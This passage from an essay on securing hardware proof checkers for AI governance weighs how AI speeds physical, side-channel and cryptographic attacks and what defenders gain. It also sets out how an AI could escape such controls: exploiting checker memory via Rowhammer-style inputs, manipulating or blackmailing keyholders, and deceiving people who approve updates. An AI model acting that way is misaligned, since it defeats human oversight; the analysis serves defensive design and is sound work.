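An attacker also has to obtain sample chips, remove their packaging, prepare the silicon and keep delicate instruments working. AI can advise on all of this, but a person or machine has to do the work, and a mistake can destroy a sample that took weeks to prepare.

The physical work limits how much time AI can save. If a fraction *q* of a project is work that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

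1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/*s*)

Suppose an attack takes 12 months, nine of them spent on analysis and three in the laboratory. If AI makes the analysis 20 times faster, that part takes about two weeks, and the whole project takes about three and a half months. Even with instant analysis, the project would take three months.

The value of *q* varies greatly between attacks:

- **Enclosures.** Cutting through a sensor mesh is mostly physical work. AI might help to plan the cut, but it would not make the drill or the ion beam faster.
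- **Side channels.** Roche recorded the signatures he needed from a YubiKey in about five minutes, after roughly two years of intermittent work on the attack. AI could probably shorten this kind of project much more.
- **Software and mathematics.** Many firmware flaws need only a copy of the code, and ROCA needed only a public key. An AI could do almost all of this work without a laboratory.

AI may therefore lower the cost of the cheapest and most scalable attacks, but help less against a strong enclosure. In the earlier example of a state that seizes 100,000 accelerators, most of the $42.5 million total goes to opening the devices, so cutting the $10 million development cost by a factor of 3.5 would save about $7 million. Finding one firmware flaw that affected all the devices would save over $30 million.

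AI could also reduce the need for rare specialists, whose time often costs more than their equipment. This would probably help a small group more than a major state, which can already hire specialists.

### An AI with no hands

An AI acting alone could still attack a device through whatever inputs it controls. Foreshadow and Plundervolt broke Intel's SGX using only software, and TPM-Fail recovered a key over a network. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, in which a program reads memory in a pattern that changes bits in neighbouring rows. He thinks a full solution would need a formal model of the memory chip's electrical and material behaviour.

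A proof checker has to process whatever proof the AI sends, so its designers would need memory in which no pattern of access disturbs other cells. They would also have to prevent a malformed proof from exploiting a bug. Tegmark and Omohundro's verifier is 300 lines of Python, but it runs on an interpreter with hundreds of thousands of lines. A real device would need a checker written in a much lower-level language, with a proof of correctness that covers its machine code.

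The AI might find it easier to get help from people. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to manipulate humans through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn against giving a small group the power to cause a catastrophe. They propose "provable meta-contracts", which would restrict how people could change a device's rule, for instance by requiring a vote. This would make one corrupted engineer less dangerous, but the votes would need their own signing keys, and an attacker could target enough keyholders to carry the vote.

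### Breaking the signature instead of the chip

ROCA let attackers calculate private keys without touching a chip, but only keys that Infineon's faulty library had generated. A weakness in the signature scheme itself would be worse, because it would make every device using the scheme vulnerable at once. Neither an intact enclosure nor a perfect proof checker would stop someone who could forge approvals.

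In 2026 AI systems began to find such weaknesses. HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

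Halving a scheme's strength in bits makes an attack far more than twice as fast. Going from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Using 10,000 processors that each perform a billion steps a second, the attack would take about three weeks.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, but later discoveries concern algorithms in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards are not affected. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's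 cybersecurity agency has confirmed the discovery is new and valid.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA, which many secure elements use for signing. The announcement is still a strong reason not to build a proof checker that depends permanently on one older algorithm. It is weaker evidence that AI will break the newer standards, though HAWK shows that a few years of expert review do not establish that a scheme is safe.

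Designers could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, for example one from a lattice-based scheme and one from a hash-based scheme. An attacker would then have to break both. The second signature would add little overhead for a device that issues few approvals.

If each synthesiser accepted only one checker, the designers could even avoid relying on an unproved assumption. The two devices would share a list of secret random numbers and use a fresh pair, *g* and *h*, for every approval. For a request written as a number *x*, the checker would send the tag

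*T* = *gx* + *h* (mod *P*)

where *P* is a large public prime. (Requests too long to write as a number below *P* need a slightly longer formula.) Someone who has seen *x* and *T* knows nothing about *g*, because every possible *g* has exactly one *h* that fits. The correct tag for a different request *y* is *T* + *g*(*y* − *x*), which is different for every *g*. A forger therefore has only a 1 in *P* chance, however much computing power or mathematical insight the forger has. With a 128-bit prime, 10,000 approvals would use up only 320 kilobytes of secret numbers.

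Cryptographers can remove the mathematical risk in this way, but the synthesiser would then have to keep the numbers secret too, whereas a public key needs no secrecy. An owner could try to steal the numbers from whichever device was easier to open.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same AI systems, which are particularly well suited to writing proofs. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives the example of single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. The proofs show that these programs cannot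 crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

The new proofs cover narrower properties than seL4's, so the two efforts are not directly comparable. But memory errors let Ledger's researchers take complete control of a bank-grade HSM in 2019, and proofs could rule out many such errors in a proof checker. Dickson accepted that AI could help find proofs but doubted that it would help much with modelling the physical world. The progress since then supports Tegmark and Omohundro on proofs about software but leaves the dispute about hardware mostly unresolved.

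AI can also attack a design before anyone manufactures it. A tool like SCA-GPT could repeat standard leakage tests on every new firmware version, whereas a laboratory might test only the version it certifies. GlitchLab could show designers which settings their detectors miss. Automated standard tests may still miss unusual flaws. For example, Coinkite's AI review did not lead anyone to the mistake in the Coldcard's random numbers.

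Defenders have an advantage over an attacker with similar AI because they know the whole design, can change it, and can spend months searching for flaws before the first device goes on sale. To benefit, they would need access to models at least as capable as the attacker's, which might be difficult if the attacker is a leading laboratory's newest unreleased system.

### Silicon cannot follow

The advantage shrinks once the device is in use. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, but a flaw in silicon usually stays until somebody replaces the chip. For example, Espressif built defences against faults into a newer version of the ESP32, which Delvaux and colleagues later broke, but owners of older chips could not install those defences.

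Attackers' tools keep improving after a device's design is fixed. Suppose a skilled team would need 16 years to break a design when it goes on sale, and better AI halves the time needed every year. After four years the same attack would take one year, and after eight years less than a month. The halving rate is only an assumption, and laboratory work would probably slow it, but a chip that looked safe when certified might not stay safe for the life of a data centre.

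Updates to a proof-checking device can replace a weak signature scheme or a faulty checker, but they also give attackers another way in, especially if an AI can deceive the people who approve them. Code that nobody can change avoids this danger but makes every mistake permanent. The best compromise is probably a very small fixed core that the designers have proved correct, with updates to everything else needing approval from several independent parties.

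Regular replacement would address the physical flaws. If designers expected a checker to resist attack for eight years at today's level of AI, they might retire it after two or three and use the newest models to attack the devices still in service. Replacement would be expensive for accelerators but much cheaper for a small checker beside a DNA synthesiser. The synthesiser would have to stop accepting the old device's approvals.
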